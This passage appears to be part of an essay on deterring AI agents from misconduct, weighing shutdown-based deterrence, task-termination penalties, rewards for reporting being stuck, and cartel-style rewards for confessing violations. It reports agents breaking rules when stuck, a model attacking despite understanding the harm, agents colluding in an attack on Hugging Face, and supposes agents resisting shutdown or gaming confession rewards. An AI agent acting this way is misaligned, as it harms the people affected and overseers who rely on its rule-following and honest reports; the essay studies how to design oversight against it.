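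Understanding a threat is different from responding to it, and the 11% to 57% are all cases in which the model attacked anyway. The figure therefore excludes every run in which a model thought about the harm and stopped. Anthropic's early edit suggests that such runs could be common.

A more basic argument against deterrence is that the fourth condition may be undesirable. An agent that cared strongly about avoiding shutdown would be easier to deter, but it would also have a reason to resist when staff needed to shut it down. The state can assume that people fear prison, but a developer would have to create an equivalent fear in a model or leave one in place, which could do more harm than the misconduct it was meant to deter.

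The best way to deter AI agents is to use penalties that work even if the agents don't care about self-preservation. Ending an agent's task, for example, can deter it as long as it cares about the task, which developers want anyway. This penalty fails when the agent is stuck, as Mythos 5 was, but a company can change that by giving a stuck agent a better option than breaking a rule.

Suppose training gives an agent credit for reporting that it can't finish within the rules, worth 30% as much as finishing. In the earlier example, where breaking the rule succeeds 60% of the time unless the monitor intervenes, a stuck agent would break it only if the chance of being caught were below 50%. Without the credit, even a 99% chance of being caught would not deter it. But the credit would also lead an agent with a 25% chance of honest success to give up and report instead. The company would have to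 set the credit high enough to deter stuck agents from breaking the rule, but low enough that other agents keep working.

A company could also reward an agent for disclosing a violation, its own or another agent's. Competition authorities similarly spare the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess from punishment. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 500 of the 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate did not take part, and a prompt report from any one of them could have saved OpenAI days.

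Rewarding disclosure could produce mostly false confessions, because harmful sessions are rare. If half of the invented company's 10 harmful sessions a day ended in a confession, and 0.1% of the harmless ones ended in a false confession to collect the reward, staff would receive about 105 confessions, only 5 of them true. Confessions would be easier to check than ordinary alerts, since the agent can point to the exact command. If the company rewarded only violations that a reviewer had confirmed, agents would gain nothing from false confessions. An agent could still commit a small violation in order to confess it, so violating a rule and confessing would have to be rewarded less than obeying it.

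The agent would also need a reason to expect the promised reward for disclosure. Unlike a cartel member promised leniency, it can't go to court if the promise is broken, and it may not remember the promise once its session ends. The most a company can do is keep its promises and publish a record of having kept them, so that later models have evidence that disclosure is rewarded.
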